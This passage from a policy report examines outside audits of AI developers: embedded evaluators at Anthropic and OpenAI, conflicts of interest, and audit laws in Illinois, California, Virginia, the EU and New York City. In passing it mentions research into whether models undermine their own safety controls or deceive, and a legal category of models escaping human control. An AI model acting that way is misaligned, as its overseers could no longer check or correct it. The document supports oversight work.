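In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

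Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea at once. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access and was working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

Critics think that daily contact could make evaluators less willing to criticise. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk would go to staff drinks and make friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and a desk in the building makes it easier to talk to staff and understand the company.

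For an image audit, one compromise would be to divide the work. A few people could spend several weeks with the developer, reading filter records and asking engineers why they chose each threshold. The testers and raters would never visit the developer or meet its staff. The audit firm could also send different people for each audit.

The other main objection is to redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answered that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that redaction would be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one.

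Amodei's rule is useful, but many findings are both unfavourable and proprietary. If an auditor discovers that a filter checks only one video frame in 30, the developer can say it is protecting its design. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, signed by more than 100 people, is stricter and would allow a time-limited redaction process only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Its signatories also ask companies to let evaluators speak directly to their boards. Neither rule specifies who settles disputes, so the contract could name an outside arbitrator and set a deadline.

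Other critics question whether evaluators would have any power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Karpf (2026) asks more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei (2026) has since proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including embedded evaluators in legislation. A law could answer Gyges's objection about authority if it stopped companies from ending evaluators' access at will.

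OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the company's first phase is much narrower. OpenAI announced it on 16 November, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

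NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

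These limits make it less likely that assessors will hear about a problem the company doesn't know about or would rather not discuss. But Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can take them into account. Neither the Apollo nor the Transluce pilot is designed to examine harmful pictures.

### The dispute over funding and ties

Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies still depend on other funders. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much research on catastrophic AI risk. He also describes a "revolving door". Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce,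 and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind AIUC-1.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people in the White House and some AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to evaluating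 models.

Ties to companies and ties to funders could bias an evaluator in different directions. An evaluator who is friends with a developer's staff might write too favourable a report. A funder concerned about catastrophe might prefer alarming findings about it, or not pay for work on sexualised pictures and stereotypes. METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold suggests that the ties didn't prevent an unwelcome conclusion, but it doesn't show whether they influenced what evaluators chose not to examine.

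An auditor's ties to a developer's competitors can also create conflicts of interest. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the auditor, but Bak-Coleman points out that the clause doesn't bar control by the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

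An audit firm could do the same by letting staff with ties explain how a system works but not judge its outputs or write the conclusions. In a small field, that would preserve more expertise than a complete ban. The Forum's letter sets firmer limits for organisations. It says the companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture may not meet the condition on other business, because it announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

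### Questions to ask about any audit report

1. Who chose the auditor, and could the developer have picked a more lenient one?
2. Who paid, and could the auditor lose future work or access because of its findings?
3. In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a competitor, held shares in either, or discussed a job with them?
4. Did the auditor help to design any of the safeguards it tested?
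5. What did the auditor ask to examine but not get to see?
6. Could the developer veto or edit the report, and does any conclusion depend on something it removed?
7. Which conclusions rest only on the developer's word?
8. What evidence shows that this team can find faults in this medium, in these languages and for these groups?
9. Did anyone else re-examine a random sample of the outputs, and how often did they disagree?
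10. If the report cites a standard or certificate, does it apply to the product or only to the company's management?
11. What change to the product would make the conclusions out of date, and has it already happened?

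## Meeting legal requirements and public pledges

Most of the audits and stress tests described so far happened because a developer agreed to them or because outsiders could work without its help. Governments have begun to require some audits. A large company that sells an image generator may soon have to deal with an Illinois audit law, two sets of European rules and a pledge made at the White House, several of which have little to do with the images its product makes.

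### An annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the law's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. Capitol News Illinois reports instead that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the state's law to apply. By either account, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit every year.

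The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

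The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and published the required reports on new models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The estimated 3 million sexualised pictures that Grok posted in eleven days would not qualify, because people asked for them and the harm came from a huge number of separate requests.

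The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and their methods.

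The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and security information, but has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state attorney general can demand the report, but the developer can redact that copy too.

The auditor recommends improvements, but a bad report doesn't take a model off the market. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer also writes the framework it must follow, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

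Before releasing a model above the computing threshold, a developer must publish which languages the model supports and what kinds of output it produces. An outside team that tests images could use that list to build its coverage grid. The Illinois auditor, however, only has to check that the company published the list, and doesn't have to test whether the filters work in each language.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

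On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider the auditor's expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for example over false statements in their reports.

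These organisations will report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. SB 813 doesn't require them to publish the results of individual audits and attaches no penalty to a bad one. But it gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

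The second law creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills, describes the registration requirement as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered person. That description is too broad. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to the registry, a university team that stress-tests an image generator on its own initiative won't have to register.

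Before the registry law passed, legislators weakened its rules on auditors working for their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit. It also bans any interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Even the weaker rule would forbid an evaluator from discussing a job with the company under audit, as one METR evaluator did with Anthropic.

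Virginia has only ordered a study, through HB 797, which doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or hold a licence. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 8 April and it took effect on 1 July. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked the commission to report by 1 November on whether a framework for independent verifiers would be feasible and, if so, whether the state could license them. The study concerns standards for preventing "personal injury and property damage", a phrase that poorly describes the harm a racist caricature does. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

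### Models and platforms in the European Union

The EU has separate rules for AI models and for the large platforms where people share the models' output. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply by other means. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits.

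| | Code of practice, safety and security chapter | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Harms | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the developer identifies | Illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, as well as gender-based violence |
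| How often | Before release; the developer generally updates its report on its most capable models every six months | At least once a year |
| Access | Adequate for the test, including model internals and a version with few safeguards where appropriate | All relevant data and premises |
| What the public sees | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The audit report and the platform's response, without confidential material |
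| After a bad result | The developer must reduce the risk to a level it has defined as acceptable; the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | The platform has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify an alternative; the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act |

The code normally requires developers to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. While qualified evaluators are scarce, developers could routinely use the second exception as an excuse.

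The code lists discrimination, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only as examples of further risks for developers to consider. The developer of an image generator could decide that none of them is a systemic risk of its model, and the evaluators would then have no duty to test for them. Stand-alone image generators may also fall below the computing threshold, even though it is a tenth of the one in Illinois.

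The Digital Services Act covers everyday harms much more directly. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of sexualised pictures. The Act requires a platform to assess such risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. This assessment may matter more than the annual audit, which could easily come months after an eleven-day surge of pictures.

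An auditor under the Act examines whether the platform met its duties, and could approve X's procedures without measuring how often Grok undressed people. The audits cover Grok only as part of X. The Act requires audits of a separate image app only if it counts as an online platform or search engine and is large enough for the Commission to designate it. This gap is serious because AI Forensics found some of the most explicit material on Grok's own website and app.

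### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

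The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

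The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must set the standards for the controls. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor had no standards to measure it against until February. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. They also don't specify which harms the auditor will examine, what it can see, what it will publish or what happens if it finds a serious fault.

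Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Anyone assessing the pledge should therefore ask each company for the contract's scope and publication terms as well as the auditor's name. It will be worth checking whether SpaceX's contract covers image harms, since the company's AI division develops Grok.

### Which rules reach everyday image harms

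The table covers the rules and pledges that concern audits, so it leaves out the UK's testing defence.

| Rule or pledge | Sexual deepfakes | Stereotyped pictures | Must testers be diverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possible, but no duty to be audited | Possible, but no duty to be audited | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Study only | No |
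| EU code of practice | Only if the developer identifies them as a systemic risk | Only if the developer identifies them as a systemic risk | No |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, on designated platforms | Yes, where they threaten fundamental rights on designated platforms | No |
| White House accord, December commitments | Not specified | Not specified | No |

Only Illinois limits its audits entirely to catastrophic risk, though the EU code focuses mostly on such risks. The California laws are broad enough to cover an audit of stereotypes, but it would be voluntary.

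The introduction to the Digital Services Act comes closest to a diversity requirement. It encourages platforms to involve groups that their services may affect when they assess risks, but this is not binding and doesn't concern the auditor's staff. Illinois calls for auditors that have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. In California, the working groups that help write the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

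CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists a greater diversity of perspectives as one advantage of outside assessment. However, a team of engineers who work only in English could qualify under all these rules. A client who wants people from the affected groups to write the prompts and judge the pictures will have to require that in the contract.

Companies may be able to satisfy several rules with one audit. SB 813 requires the California agency to accept existing reports that meet its requirements, as far as practicable. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it includes audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. Hiring an auditor under the White House accord is unlikely to be enough, because the accord has no comparable rules on access, independence or publication.

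### A warning from New York City

New York City already requires audits of AI software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Under a 2021 law, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

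For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most often selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The audit law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

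In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the law by having 155 student investigators search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other evidence. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and if they decide the tools don't, they don't have to publish anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

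The wording also encourages employers to keep poor audit results private. An audit with a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer with such a result has a strong reason to decide that its recruiters make the real decisions.

Weak enforcement made the problem worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

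Illinois has avoided part of this problem. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. From 2028, a journalist could compare that list with the audits on companies' websites. A developer could still claim to be below the computing threshold, which is hard for outsiders to check, but it couldn't avoid the requirements by claiming that a human makes the final decision. A law on image generators could also require any company that considers itself exempt to publish its reasons.

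### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits, as for compulsory testing in the UK, is that a careless developer can otherwise avoid finding faults by not looking for them. A law can also give auditors a right to access that doesn't depend on the client's goodwill, and require that results be published even if the client dislikes them.

Experts favoured audits before most of these rules existed. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias and discrimination. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible. At least 62% therefore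 thought audits would be effective against bias, which the Illinois audits don't cover.

The survey is weaker evidence for the audits that governments have required. It assumed that measures would be legally compulsory, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, and New York City's law fell short on oversight at least. It also described audits that would let auditors fine-tune the model or give them other suitable technical access. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, worked in industry, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge possible response bias. The results show that these specialists trusted the idea of a good audit, but they can't show how much harm audits prevent.

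#### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners against the most extreme risks of AI object that audits put the burden of proof on the public. Under most current arrangements, a company may release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous. Evaluators look for that danger, often with charitable or public money, and admit that they can't certify a model as safe. These critics think developers should have to prove their products safe before release. They also argue that funding for evaluations diverts effort from campaigns for laws that would attach consequences to the results.

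Defenders of evaluation reply that the public already carries this burden unless a law places it elsewhere, and that legislators are more likely to shift it if competent testers exist. They compare AI with medicines. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, the United States began to require evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. A 1962 law required proof of effectiveness too, and could build on an existing agency and methods.

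The critics are right about Illinois, where a model stays on sale whatever the auditor finds. But they object to the consequences of an audit, which a law can change. For example, a developer might claim that its image editor sexualises a clothed colleague in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the public has to disprove this, the editor stays on sale until outsiders collect enough failures. If the developer has to prove it, the editor can't go on sale until it has passed about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. The auditor would do much the same work in both cases. Requiring developers to prove safety works less well for risks such as loss of control, because there may be no number of clean tests that would be enough.

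#### Who can afford it

The other common objection is that compulsory audits entrench large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free for running its models. That is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million. Desai also warns that small developers may be unable to afford assurance.

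Legislators can respond by exempting small companies, as Illinois does. The cost of investigating 1,200 agents is also a poor guide to the cost of testing an image app. In the plan for 40 testers, their pay came to $25,600, about 1.3% of that start-up's revenue, not counting raters, lawyers and the audit firm's own staff. A common fund could cover some of these costs for small developers.

The same objection applies to audit firms. A large accounting firm can handle registration fees and paperwork more easily than a group of disability advocates who can recognise a demeaning picture. California's registry law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting small specialist groups work as subcontractors for a registered auditor.

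An exemption based on revenue is harder to defend for image harms than for catastrophic risks. Training a model that could help build a weapon may be expensive, but a handful of people can put an openly available image model into an app that undresses women. For such products, a law could base the duty on what the app does, requiring a short standard test from small developers and a full audit from large ones.
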